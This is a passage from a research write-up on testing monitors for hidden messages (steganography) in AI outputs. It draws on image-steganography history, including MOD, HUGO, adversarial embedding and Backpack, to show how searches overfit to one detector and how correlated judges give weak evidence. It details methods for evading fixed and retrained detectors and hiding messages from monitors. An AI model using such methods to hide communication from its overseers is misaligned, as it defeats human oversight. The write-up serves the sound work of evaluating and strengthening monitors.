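Under these conditions, the expected value of V among cases with V + X ≥ t approaches the average of V over all cases as t grows, so in the limit selection has no effect on the average true value. A companion theorem shows that if the errors have sufficiently light tails, as normal errors do, and V has no upper bound, the expected value of V among the selected cases grows without limit as t rises.

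How strongly selection favors schemes that are hard in general depends on the tail of the error X. At a threshold of 10, a scheme of average general difficulty needs an error above 10 to pass, while one that is 2 units harder needs an error above 8. If X is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the harder scheme is about 80 million times as likely to pass, so nearly everything that passes is unusually hard. If X has a heavy tail, with the chance of an error above x proportional to 1/x³, the harder scheme is only about twice as likely to pass. At a threshold of 100, the heavy tail makes it only 6 percent more likely to pass, so selection hardly favors it.

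The theorem must be applied carefully here because miss rates cannot exceed 100 percent, and no bounded quantity has a heavy tail in the strict sense. Kwa and colleagues face the same issue with reward models, the programs that score answers during training, because these accept only a finite set of inputs. They call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if it behaves that way over the range that matters. The blind spot above has no infinite tail either, but messages that exploit it still come to dominate the search.

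Intermediate cases exist too. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, assuming that the true value is bounded. With independent normal errors, the true value of the winner keeps rising toward its maximum as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails are somewhat heavier, it levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the average, often after an initial rise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a worse result in a similar setup. If the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

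Even normally distributed errors don't guarantee that selection improves the true value if the errors depend on that value. Gui and colleagues show that when the errors vary most among candidates of low true value, the winner can be worse than a random pick. This could happen with hidden messages. A crude scheme may be obvious to most monitors but invisible to one that checks for other features, while a subtle scheme gets middling scores from all of them. A search against that one monitor would then favor crude schemes, which other monitors would find *easier* than average to detect. Kwa and colleagues give a similar counterexample, in which the error averages zero at every true value and has light tails, yet selection achieves nothing in the limit.

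Two studies offer some evidence on how often this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of the reward models they examined were mostly consistent with light tails. In Gui and colleagues' real data, declines with growing N were rare and all occurred in code generation. Neither study tested monitors for hidden messages, whose tails might be different. Researchers can look for the problem by running the search at several sizes and testing each winner on an unrelated monitor. If the unrelated monitor's miss rate stalls or falls while monitor A's keeps rising, the search is probably selecting mainly for monitor A's quirks. Even if both miss rates are still rising at 500 schemes, the problem could appear by 5,000, because a larger search may find a rare blind spot that the smaller one missed.

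### Why agreement between similar monitors is weak evidence

This depends on the monitors being really unrelated. In the selection model, the expected score on a second monitor is the best score on A multiplied by the correlation between the two monitors' scores. The correlation is 0.60 for related monitors and 0.30 for unrelated ones, which gives the 1.94 and 0.97 in the table. Research on language models that judge other models gives some idea of which correlations are realistic.

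Models share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. In a larger set of 349 models, those from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more, and so did more accurate models. Models from different companies can still make nearly all the same mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

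Panels of judges therefore contain less independent evidence than their size suggests. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and no number of further judges with that correlation could bring the total above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Changing the prompt helps even less than changing the model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, the correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and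 the 21 were worth about 2.6 votes.

The strongest models may be the most alike in their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If that correlation carried over to monitors for hidden messages, a scheme that scored 3.24 on one of them would be expected to score 1.81 on another, even though three different companies built them. It may not carry over, because these judges compared the quality of ordinary responses.

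Suppose a researcher optimizes messages against monitor A and finds that ten related monitors also miss them. Averaging the ten scores removes most of the individual quirks and leaves G + F, but we can't tell from the average how much of this sum is general difficulty, and adding more related monitors does not help. In the model, the variance of G is 0.30 before any test. Scores from an unlimited number of related monitors reduce it only to 0.15, while scores from just three mutually unrelated monitors, including A, reduce it to 0.13. If a close relative of A catches the messages easily, that result is more informative, because it means the search has almost certainly found a quirk.

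The monitor should also differ from the model that writes the messages. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that language models rate answers more favorably when the answering model makes mistakes similar to their own, even after accounting for that model's accuracy. The paper concludes that using a held-out model as the judge is not enough to avoid this bias. The judges in the study assessed whether answers were correct, but a monitor might well be lenient in the same way toward text that resembles its own.

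Mixing strong and weak models can provide more independent evidence. In the experiments by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of leading models and small open models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and a weak monitor may miss optimized messages because it misses most things. Its miss rate on hand-designed schemes with the same payload is therefore needed as a baseline. If it catches those schemes but misses the optimized messages, the search has found something that is hard for more than one kind of monitor.

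## Image experiments with a detector that stays fixed

The clearest recorded case of overfitting to a monitor comes from image steganography. MOD (Model Optimized Distortion), a scheme for hiding messages in images, was tuned by a search against a detector that used 548 image statistics. That detector could then barely tell images with MOD messages from clean ones, and two similar detectors did little better. But *On Dangers of Overtraining Steganography to Incomplete Cover Model* (Kodovský, Fridrich and Holub, 2011) describes a detector that measured much the same statistics over a wider range and made almost no mistakes. Jessica Fridrich worked on both MOD and the detector that defeated it.

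### Hiding data at the lowest cost

A JPEG file stores an image in blocks of 8 by 8 coefficients. One coefficient in each block gives the average brightness, and the other 63, called AC coefficients, describe the detail. A sender hides data by raising or lowering some AC coefficients by one. Researchers measure the payload in bits per nonzero AC coefficient, so a payload of 0.10 means one hidden bit for every ten nonzero AC coefficients.

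To decide which coefficients to change, most modern schemes minimize a distortion function. The designer gives every possible change a cost, and the total distortion is the sum of the costs:

D(x, y) = Σ ρᵢ(x, yᵢ)

Here x is the cover, y is the image with the message in it, and ρᵢ(x, yᵢ) is the cost of giving coefficient i the value yᵢ. The cost is zero if the coefficient is unchanged. Many different sets of changes can carry the same message, and a coding program looks for the set with the lowest total cost. If either one change with a cost of 5 or two changes with a cost of 1 each would carry the message, the program makes the two changes.

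The costs are supposed to reflect how much each change would help a detector. Filler's 2011 Binghamton doctoral dissertation, *Imperfect Stegosystems*, presents codes that come close to the theoretical minimum total cost for any given set of costs. The receiver does not need to know the costs to read the message, so the sender can choose them freely. Filler argued that, with the coding problem nearly solved, the biggest remaining gains in security would come from better costs.

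Designers mostly chose costs by rule of thumb. Changes in a smooth sky are easy to notice, so they get a high cost, while changes in grass or gravel get a low one. Butora, Yousfi and Fridrich point out in *Turning Cost-Based Steganography into Model-Based* that these costs have no direct link to detectability. The hand-designed scheme nsF5 uses an even simpler rule. It never changes coefficients that are zero and gives all other AC coefficients the same cost, so it makes as few changes as possible. When Filler wrote, nsF5 was reputed to be the most secure JPEG scheme for a sender without an uncompressed original.

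### What the detector measures

The steganalyzers of this period first reduced each image to a list of several hundred statistics. A classifier then learned to tell covers from images with hidden messages using only these statistics.

Some of the statistics are plain counts, such as how many coefficients have the value 3. Others count pairs. A co-occurrence table, for example, records how often a coefficient with the value 1 has a coefficient with the value 2 at the same position in the next block. Hiding a message changes these counts slightly, and the classifier learns the pattern of the changes.

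The classifier's only information about the image is what is on the list, so no amount of training will help it detect a scheme that disturbs only things the list leaves out.

In the experiments below, the detector's list of statistics stays fixed, but the researchers trained a new classifier on examples from each scheme they tested. A high P_E (the detection error, where 0.5 is guessing) therefore means that the detector failed even after seeing thousands of examples. This is a harder test for a scheme than most fixed text monitors would provide, but it still turned out to be too easy.

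### The Feature-Correction Method

An earlier scheme, OutGuess (2001), had failed in the same way. It hid data in JPEG images and then made further changes to restore the overall count of every coefficient value. This defeated detectors that used only those counts, but detectors that used relations between coefficients could still find the hidden data. Researchers published successful attacks of this kind for the next ten years.

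Kodovský and Fridrich (2008), in *On Completeness of Feature Spaces in Blind Steganalysis*, tried the same idea with a much longer list. Their Feature-Correction Method, or FCM, approximately preserves 274 statistics at once. It measures the damage to them as

d(x, y) = Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / varᵢ

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the values of statistic i before and after embedding, and varᵢ is how much that statistic normally varies between covers. The method sets aside some of the coefficients and hides the message in the rest. Each change there can go up or down by one, and FCM picks the direction that does less damage. It then alters the coefficients that it set aside, by one or two, purely to push the statistics back toward their original values.

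Kodovský and Fridrich were mainly interested in the list of statistics. If a scheme preserves every statistic on a list and a different detector still catches it, the list does not fully describe what covers look like. The optimized messages are then useful because their overfitting shows that the fixed detector is missing something.

FCM made messages harder to detect with the 274 statistics, but a tiny change to the detector made them easier to detect again. The detector calculates the statistics using a reference image, which estimates what the clean image would have looked like. It makes the reference by cutting 4 pixels off the image in each direction and compressing it again, so that the block boundaries fall in new places. Kodovský and Fridrich changed the cut from 4 by 4 pixels to 2 by 4. The detector still used the same statistics, but their values shifted slightly, and FCM had not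 corrected for the new values. Each correction also changes the image, so it can disturb properties that the detector was not measuring at the time.

### Tuning MOD on 80 image pairs

Filler knew about FCM's weakness and looked for costs that would still work on unfamiliar images and against unfamiliar statistics. Filler and Fridrich's method gives the costs adjustable parameters and uses a search procedure to set them, rather than correcting the statistics directly.

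The simpler version for JPEG images, the inter-block version, compares each coefficient with those at the same position in the four neighboring blocks. It has one parameter for each difference from −6 to 6 and one for all larger differences, which makes 14. A fuller version has another 14 for neighbors within the same block. One round of the search works like this:

1. The program hides random messages in 80 covers using the current costs, at a payload of 0.5. This gives 80 pairs of images, each with and without a message.
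2. It calculates the 548 statistics for every image.
3. It fits a simple linear classifier to the two groups and measures the margin, which is the width of the gap between them.
4. A standard search method, Nelder–Mead, uses the margins of earlier candidates to suggest new parameters. A narrower margin counts as better.

The covers and the random messages stay the same from round to round. Training a full detector on thousands of images for every candidate would have taken too long, so the margin served as a quick substitute for P_E. The abstract on Binghamton University's page for the work presents the small number of images as an advantage because it speeds up the search.

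The results depended heavily on the choice of substitute. On uncompressed images, Filler also tried a smoother score, the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how far apart two sets of data are. The search steadily improved this score over about 200 rounds, but the images did not get harder for the full detector. The best P_E in that run, 0.26, came at the start.

With the margin as the score, both versions of MOD could carry more than twice the payload of nsF5 in JPEG images at the same level of detectability. The version with 14 parameters did better than the one with 28, even though setting the larger version's extra parameters to zero would have made the two equivalent. Filler attributes this to the search getting stuck at a local optimum.

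### The tests that MOD passed

Filler then did what a careful researcher should do and tried two held-out detectors.

The first detector used the same 548 statistics but cropped the image by 2 by 4 pixels instead of 4 by 4. That change had exposed FCM, but MOD did about as well as before. The second detector used the original 548 statistics and another 686 that describe differences between neighboring pixels, for a total of 1,234. MOD still did well against it. Filler took this as a sign that the search had not overtrained the scheme to one set of statistics, and Kodovský and colleagues also report no sign of overtraining in the early experiments.

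That was a fair conclusion on the evidence available, but the two held-out detectors had a lot in common with the target. The first was nearly a copy of it, and the second contained it. Even the 686 new statistics shared one of the target's limitations, because they cover only pixel differences from −3 to 3 and do not distinguish larger ones.

### How the ranking reversed

Kodovský and colleagues first looked at which coefficients MOD changed. The co-occurrence table for neighboring blocks in the 548 statistics only covers values from −2 to 2. At a payload of 0.10, 95 percent of MOD's changes were to coefficients outside that range.

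They extended the range of the table and of a related group of statistics, which gave a new list of 882 statistics. Then they tested MOD's inter-block version and nsF5 with both lists, at a payload of 0.10.

| Scheme | P_E with the 548 statistics MOD was tuned on | P_E with the 882 extended statistics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MOD, inter-block version | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| nsF5 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

MOD seems far harder to detect than nsF5 when the detector uses the original list, but with the extended list the detector gets only 2 judgments in 100 wrong on MOD, and nsF5 is harder to detect.

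The nsF5 row makes this result convincing. The second detector was much worse than the first at catching nsF5, so the collapse has to do with MOD in particular and not with the second detector being better overall. (Apparently the 882 statistics replaced the original ones and left out some that reveal nsF5.) A classifier with both sets of statistics should do roughly as well on each scheme as the better of the two detectors, which would put P_E at about 0.02 for MOD and 0.18 for nsF5. Against that classifier, the search would have made messages easier to find than those of nsF5, which just makes as few changes as possible.

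This result is worse than the partial loss of advantage that the selection model predicts on average for normally distributed scores. MOD behaved more like the heavy-tailed case, where one large blind spot determines the outcome.

Filler's dissertation lists the 14 costs the search found, and in hindsight the blind spot is visible in them. When a coefficient is changed, each neighbor with the same value adds 0.64 to the cost, and each neighbor that differs by more than 6 adds 0.0075, the lowest of all. The total is the sum over four neighbors, so the cost is 2.56 for a coefficient that matches all four and 0.03, about 85 times lower, for an unusual one that differs from all four by more than 6.

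The table of costs doesn't show whether the search had learned something about images or something about the detector, though, so it would have been hard to spot a problem from the table alone. Large differences between neighbors mark busy areas, where changes are harder to notice, so a good scheme would also give changes there low costs. Other entries look like noise. A difference of −5 has a cost of 0.019 and a difference of +5 has a cost of 0.208, and there is no obvious reason for that gap in natural images.

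### What kind of held-out monitor helps

The MOD case is direct evidence that passing a held-out monitor can mean very little. The two held-out monitors in Filler's tests had the same blind spot as the detector used in the search. The third detector's advantage was that it measured something else, even though it used fewer statistics than the 1,234 that MOD had already passed.

Kodovský and colleagues, however, picked the third detector's statistics after they had seen where MOD put its changes. A detector drawn at random from those in use in 2011 might well have failed to detect MOD. The scheme was hard to detect for several existing detectors but easy for anyone who studied it first, and steganography research normally assumes an opponent who has done so.

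An AI monitor that misses messages like MOD's has a gap, even if other monitors catch them. But catching them doesn't necessarily make a monitor strong, since the third detector caught nearly all of MOD's messages and still did badly on nsF5's.

Filler's results for uncompressed images are hard to judge for the same reason. The search tuned up to 730 parameters, again on 80 random images. The resulting schemes did well when tested with the list of 1,234 statistics and on a second collection of photographs, and they outperformed HUGO, a leading scheme of the time. The attack on MOD was on the JPEG version, so it isn't direct evidence about these schemes, but they passed tests much like the ones MOD passed.

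### HUGO and the edge of its model

HUGO was protected against overfitting in a different way, by its size. Filler developed it with Tomáš Pevný and Patrick Bas for a public contest in breaking steganography, which *Break Our Steganographic System* (Bas, Filler and Pevný, 2011) later described. The scheme hides data in the pixels of uncompressed images. For every row of four neighboring pixels, it takes the three differences between adjacent pixels and counts how often each combination of differences occurs. Its distortion function penalizes changes to these counts, especially for common combinations.

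HUGO's model covers differences from −90 to 90. That is 181 possible values for each of three differences, and the model has two sets of such counts, so the number of statistics is

2 × 181³ = 11,859,482

*Using High-Dimensional Image Models to Perform Highly Undetectable Steganography* (2010), which introduced HUGO, explains that the designers wanted a model this large to avoid the known weaknesses of schemes that preserved only a few hundred statistics.

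Kodovský and colleagues found a weakness at the limit of HUGO's model, which takes account of a difference of 90 between two neighboring pixels but treats a difference of 91 as out of range. HUGO therefore handles pixels on either side of the limit differently, and this leaves a trace in the number of neighboring pairs that differ by a given amount. Kodovský and colleagues added just four of these counts, for differences of 89, 90, 91 and 92, to an existing detector. At a payload of 0.4 bits per pixel, this cut the detector's P_E by about a third, from 0.196 to 0.128.

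The four numbers also worked as a detector by themselves. Its success hardly depended on the payload, so hiding less would not have helped the sender. It worked best on noisy and highly textured images, which would otherwise be the best covers for a scheme like HUGO.

The repair changed one parameter, raising the model's limit from 90 to 255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the model now covers every possible difference and has no edge. Kodovský and colleagues suggest a similar repair for MOD, tuning it on statistics with a wider range.

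HUGO's flaw did much less damage than MOD's, possibly because of how the two schemes were designed. People wrote HUGO's cost formula, and its edge was an oversight that affected a small share of pixel pairs. MOD's costs came from a search that was rewarded for every change the detector failed to register, and MOD ended up making nearly all its changes where one of the detector's main tables had no entries. But these are only two schemes, and they also differ in image format, payload and much else.

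### Costs without a target detector

Kodovský and colleagues concluded that designers should use rich and diverse models of what covers look like. They also observed that a large number of statistics is not enough to make a scheme secure, and that a detector doesn't need many statistics to break a scheme.

Some designers stopped tuning against detectors. Holub, Fridrich and Denemark (2014), in *Universal distortion function for steganography in an arbitrary domain*, repeat the warning that a scheme optimized against a particular set of statistics can be more detectable to a warden who uses different ones. Their scheme, UNIWARD, bases the penalty for each change on the image itself. It filters the image in three directions and assigns a high penalty if the content is predictable in any of them. Changes on an edge get a high penalty because the edge is predictable along its length, while changes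 in gravel get a low one.

This removes the particular detector from the design, but minimizing a distortion function is still a search, and it will exploit any error in the distortion values. Holub and colleagues give an example from schemes in which the sender has the uncompressed original. Before compression, a coefficient might be 2.5, halfway between two whole numbers. Rounding it down seems no worse than rounding it up, so the usual formula assigns that change zero distortion. At high image quality, many of these zero-distortion changes fall in four of the 64 positions in each block. The coding program concentrates changes in those positions, and a detector that keeps separate statistics for each position can detect this even when the payload is small. Holub and colleagues forbade such changes in those four positions, though they admit this is not the best possible remedy.

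UNIWARD also became easier to detect. An abstract published by SPIE, a professional society for optics, describes a later set of statistics that accounts for each pixel's position within the JPEG blocks. These statistics improved detection of several modern schemes, with the largest improvement for the JPEG version of UNIWARD. A scheme designed without a target detector avoids overfitting to one, but it can still have flaws that nobody has looked for yet.

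It is uncertain how far these results carry over to text. The detectors in these experiments were small classifiers that used handwritten lists of statistics with hard limits, such as 2 or 90. Those limits made the blind spots unusually sharp and easy to find, since Kodovský and colleagues could compare MOD's changes with the limits of the table. A language model used as a monitor has no such list. Its blind spots may be more gradual, which would give a search less to exploit, but they would also be much harder to diagnose. The problem of near-copies probably does carry over. Giving the same language model a reworded prompt and calling it a held-out monitor looks a lot like changing the cut from 4 by 4 pixels to 2 by 4. Neural steganalyzers, which learn what to measure, are somewhat closer to language model monitors.

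## Image experiments in which the detector is retrained

A neural steganalyzer can learn from the messages that fool it. If an operator obtains some optimized messages and retrains the detector on them, researchers can measure how much of the difficulty of detecting such messages remains.

### Steering changes by a detector's gradient

Weixuan Tang and colleagues ran such a test in 2018, in *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography*. Their method, adversarial embedding, starts from the costs of J-UNIWARD, the JPEG version of the hand-designed scheme UNIWARD. For some coefficients, it halves the cost of the change that would make the image look cleaner, according to the target detector's gradient, and doubles the cost of the opposite change.

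The target was a 20-layer neural network that Tang and colleagues had trained on 250,000 cover images and the same images with J-UNIWARD messages. They also used two detectors that the method did not target, GFR and DCTR, which rely on 17,000 and 8,000 hand-designed statistics. They tested all three before and after retraining on 150,000 pairs of images made with adversarial embedding. The errors below are percentages, at a payload of 0.4 bits per nonzero AC coefficient.

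| Detector | J-UNIWARD | Adversarial embedding, before retraining | Adversarial embedding, after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network (the target) | 18.1 | 58.5 | 25.8 |
| GFR | 30.4 | 35.3 | 34.2 |
| DCTR | 36.2 | 38.1 | 37.9 |

Unlike P_E, these error rates depend on a threshold set in advance, so they can exceed 50 percent. Before retraining, the target detector missed 99.6 percent of the messages and flagged 17.5 percent of the clean images.

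Retraining removed most of the target's extra error. A network trained on the same smaller set of images with ordinary J-UNIWARD messages had an error of 18.7 percent, so the advantage of adversarial embedding fell from 40 percentage points to about 7. For the retrained network, an adversarial payload of 0.4 was about as hard to detect as a J-UNIWARD payload of 0.3, so the sender could still hide a third more data at the same risk.

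GFR and DCTR also did worse on adversarial embedding than on J-UNIWARD, by 5 and 2 points, and retraining them made little difference. Unfamiliarity therefore doesn't explain their extra error, and part of the difficulty seems to be general. Tang and colleagues suggest that a strong detector trained on so many images has learned a lot about what covers look like, so evading it preserves real properties of images. They checked this on 10,000 images by measuring the distance between messages and covers in GFR's statistics. It was 21 percent smaller than for J-UNIWARD, even though adversarial embedding changed slightly more coefficients.

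### Why less alteration works better

The method uses the gradient only as much as it needs to. About 19 percent of the images had no adversarial changes, because the target already missed the ordinary J-UNIWARD message in them. One reason for limiting the gradient's use is that a coefficient can carry the most information when raising it and lowering it are equally likely, so skewing the costs to favor one direction forces the sender to change more coefficients for the same payload.

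Tang and colleagues tested whether using the gradient more heavily makes messages easier for a retrained detector to find. They turned off the minimization and applied the gradient to a fixed share of every image.

| Share of each image exposed to the gradient | Target's error before retraining | Error after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As little as needed | 58.5 | 25.8 |
| 10 percent | 33.3 | 23.3 |
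| 30 percent | 52.3 | 22.8 |
| 50 percent | 56.9 | 18.7 |

With half of each image exposed, the messages still fooled the original target, but the retrained detector detected them exactly as well as it detected J-UNIWARD messages, so they were no longer harder to detect in general.

In another run, the share was 30 percent and the adversarial changes were in the same positions in every image. The target's error was 52.4 percent, almost the same as with random positions. The retrained detector's error fell to 14.6 percent, lower than for J-UNIWARD. A researcher with only the fixed target could not have known whether these messages were easier or harder to detect than the hand-designed ones.

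The effect is even larger in uncompressed images. Shi, Tondi and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding*, varied the exposed share from zero to the whole image. Exposing the whole image worked best against the fixed target, whose error was 58.7 percent, but a detector retrained on such images got only 0.2 percent wrong. The error on the hand-designed baseline was 20.9 percent. With 5 percent of each image exposed, the target's error fell to 39.0 percent, but the retrained detector's rose to 26.7 percent.

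Retraining can also make a detector worse. One that Shi and colleagues trained on images with a 10 percent share missed 97 percent of ordinary baseline messages, while the original detector had missed 24 percent. An operator who retrains on optimized messages therefore needs to check that the detector still catches ordinary ones.

In practice, neither the operator, who trains the detector, nor the sender knows which share the other will use. Shi and colleagues treated this as a game and looked for its equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on by changing only its own. Each side may choose at random among several shares. At equilibrium, the detector's error was 29 to 31 percent, depending on which shares the researchers allowed, so the sender kept an advantage of 8 to 10 points over the baseline. Training a single detector on a mixture of shares cut the error to 20.7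 percent in one version of the game, which removed the sender's advantage, but only to 28.8 percent in the other. The sender could not respond to the mixed training in either version.

### The min-max protocol

Tang and colleagues ran five rounds in which the sender attacked the latest version of the detector and the operator then retrained it. Every attack worked, with errors of around 60 percent, and retraining always undid most of the damage. The retrained detector's error was 25.8 percent after the first round and 23.2 percent after the fifth, so the messages were slightly easier to detect after four more rounds of optimization. The researchers concluded that whichever side moves last has a great advantage.

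In those rounds, the sender only had to beat the newest detector. Solène Bernard, Patrick Bas, John Klein and Tomáš Pevný designed a protocol in which the old detectors stay in play. Bernard, Pevný and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Adversarial Embeddings for Better Steganography*, applied it to J-UNIWARD, and a later paper by the same four, *Optimizing Additive Approximations of Non-Additive Distortion Functions*, sets out the loop. It works like this:

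1. Train a detector on covers and on messages made with an existing scheme. This detector is the first member of a set.
2. Attack the set by making new versions of each image, with the message inside, that are meant to get past its detectors.
3. Score the versions with every detector in the set, and note the highest suspicion score that each version gets. Keep the version whose highest score is lowest.
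4. Train a new detector to tell the kept images from covers.
5. Add the new detector to the set and go back to step 2.

The protocol is named after its third step, which picks the minimum of the maximum scores. Suppose that two detectors score one version of an image 0.1 and 0.8, and another version 0.4 and 0.5. The averages are equal, but the protocol keeps the second version because its highest score is 0.5 rather than 0.8. The highest score matters because an operator with both detectors could use whichever one works best.

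The sender can run the whole loop alone, without the operator's detector, but has to guess what kind of detector the operator has. *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game*, the journal version, states that the loop converges to an effective scheme if the assumed set of detectors is rich enough and the sender has a way to evade a single detector.

In the 2019 experiments, the error rose from 7 to 20 percent for XuNet, the neural network design that Tang and colleagues had also attacked. It rose about as much, from 10 to 23 percent, for a simple classifier using GFR's statistics, although the protocol never targeted that classifier. The gain also depends on the images' JPEG quality. In *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game*, XuNet's error rose from 7.1 to 20.7 percent in eight rounds at quality 75, and from 23.4 to 49.2 percent in three rounds at quality 95.

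### The flaw that Backpack corrected

The protocol still used adversarial embedding for its attacks, and this was a weakness. Bernard, Bas and colleagues (2022), in *Backpack*, scored the images from each round with every detector trained up to that point. The images got past the newest detector, but older ones could still recognize them, so an operator who had kept an old detector would have caught the hidden messages.

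This is because adversarial embedding calculates the gradient once, for one detector, and adjusts the costs once. It cannot check whether the adjustment makes the image more suspicious to the other detectors. Backpack, which replaces it, takes many small steps. After each step, it scores the image again with all the detectors and next targets the one that scores it as most suspicious. It stops when every detector scores the image as less suspicious than the clean original, or when it reaches a step limit.

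Small steps are awkward here because a change to a coefficient is always a whole number, −1, 0 or +1, and whole numbers do not have useful gradients. Backpack therefore adjusts the costs, which can take any value. The costs determine the probability of making change j to coefficient i:

P(i, j) = e^(−λρᵢⱼ) / Σₖ e^(−λρᵢₖ)

Here ρᵢⱼ is the cost of the change, and the sum runs over the three possible changes. The program sets λ so that the total entropy of the changes, which is the amount of information they can carry, equals the length of the message. This keeps the payload constant as the costs vary. To get a gradient, Backpack allows fractional changes such as 0.7 and brings them closer to whole numbers as the search goes on. It accepts the result only if the image also passes with whole-number changes.

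Bernard and colleagues ran the protocol for seven rounds with each attack, targeting only XuNet. The images had a quality of 75 and a payload of 0.4. The table also includes SRNet, another neural network, and lists errors as percentages.

| Images | XuNet (targeted) | SRNet | DCTR | GFR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| J-UNIWARD | 7.5 | 6.0 | 16.2 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial embedding | 22.0 | 10.7 | 26.7 | 25.8 |
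| Backpack | 47.6 | 15.6 | 32.9 | 31.5 |

A new XuNet trained on Backpack's images still had an error of 47.6 percent, which is close to guessing. Researchers who tested only that design might have concluded that the messages were nearly undetectable, but SRNet was right about 84 percent of the time. Retraining the targeted design is therefore not enough to rule out overfitting, because a search can find weaknesses that persist however often the design is retrained.

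The other columns are still good evidence that Backpack's images are harder to detect in general. Every untargeted detector's error was at least twice as high on them as on J-UNIWARD's images, and higher than on the older attack's. It is also hard to predict which detectors will share a weakness. SRNet is a neural network like XuNet, but its error rose by 10 points while GFR's rose by more than 21, though this may be because SRNet is a stronger detector.

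*Optimizing Additive Approximations of Non-Additive Distortion Functions* defines a scheme's security against a set of detectors as the lowest error any of them achieves. This is a sensible way to read the table because a scheme gets no credit for confusing one detector that the operator could replace. SRNet has the lowest error of the four detectors in every row, so security rises from 6.0 percent for J-UNIWARD to 10.7 percent for the older attack and 15.6 percent for Backpack.

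The table also shows a problem with using optimized messages to compare monitors. Of the four detectors, XuNet is the second best at detecting J-UNIWARD messages but the worst at detecting Backpack's, behind even DCTR, whose error on J-UNIWARD is twice XuNet's. Someone who used Backpack's images to choose between the four would reject XuNet mainly because the search had targeted it. A fair comparison needs messages from a search that targeted none of the detectors, or all of them equally.

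### Where the gains stop

Backpack's costs were also tuned to the payload. Bernard and colleagues took costs optimized against three network designs at a payload of 0.4 and used them to hide messages of other lengths. The messages were harder to detect than J-UNIWARD's at payloads of 0.3 and above but easier to detect at 0.1 and 0.2, although smaller payloads are normally safer. The costs did not transfer to new kinds of covers either. Messages were highly detectable when they were hidden in images from one source using costs optimized on another.

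Sometimes a detector catches almost every message, which leaves the search little to exploit. When a program opens a JPEG file saved at quality 100, it rounds the pixel values, and a hidden message makes the rounding errors larger on average. A version of XuNet given only these errors missed 3 of 5,000 messages at a payload of 0.1 and flagged no clean images. Bernard and colleagues cut the payload to 0.01 so that the protocol might be able to evade the detector. The detector's error then rose from 6 to 36 percent in four rounds. A failed search at one payload is therefore weak evidence that a monitor is safe at a lower one.

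More rounds do not always help. In uncompressed images, the error of newly trained detectors rose from 15 to 20 percent in the first two rounds, then fell and began to fluctuate. Bernard and colleagues attribute this to what they call overshooting. Backpack can make images that every existing detector classifies as covers, but it introduces changes that a future detector can learn to spot. In theory the fluctuations eventually die out, but the researchers lacked the resources to run the protocol long enough to see this.

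### Comparing fixed and retrained detectors

Working with a fixed detector takes much less data and computation. Retraining took 4,000 pairs of labeled images in the Backpack experiments and 150,000 in Tang and colleagues' experiments, and repeated rounds multiply the work. When Backpack attacked three network designs at once, it needed about 16 minutes per image in the third round. At that rate, 10,000 images would occupy one graphics processor for nearly four months. From the fourth round on, the processor's memory could not hold all the detectors, so the researchers attacked only those from the three most recent rounds.

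In return, the extra tests narrow down what a high error means.

| Detector used for the test | What the researcher needs | What a high error suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The target, unchanged | Nothing new | The search worked |
| The target's design, retrained | Examples and a training run | This design struggles even with examples |
| Another design, unchanged | A second detector | Other existing detectors would miss the messages too |
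| Another design, retrained | A second detector, examples and a training run | The messages are probably hard in general |

Each test still needs a baseline from a hand-designed embedding method, measured with a detector of the same design trained in the same way. GFR's error on adversarial embedding was 34.2 percent, only 3.8 points higher than its error on the hand-designed J-UNIWARD.

Work since Backpack suggests that it still matters which detector the sender has. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2025), in *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography*, studied senders who spread a message over many images and use a detector to decide how much each image should carry. The payload such a sender can hide safely grows roughly as c × n^γ, where n is the number of images. When the sender's detector differs from the warden's, both c and γ generally fall, whichever side has the better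 detector. Because γ falls, the sender loses a larger share of the safe payload as the number of images grows.

*Stego Battlefield* (2026), a benchmark for image steganography and detectors, covers senders who tune public methods or train their own, but it does not assume a sender who knows the detector's internals and fully adapts to them. A detector could do well on it and still miss most messages hidden by methods like Backpack.

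Whether to test an AI monitor with a retrained or a fixed detector depends on whether the operator is likely to have examples for retraining. Nobody has examples of future AI channels, so the monitor will first face such a channel without having been trained on it, as the fixed detectors did in these experiments. An error rate measured after retraining may therefore understate the monitor's error. An error rate measured on the detector that the search attacked probably overstates it, unless the AI system has also had the chance to practice against that monitor. The closest match to the first encounter is a detector of another design that has not been retrained. In the experiments of Tang and colleagues, the error of such a detector rose by only 2 to 5 points.

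## Search loops run by language models

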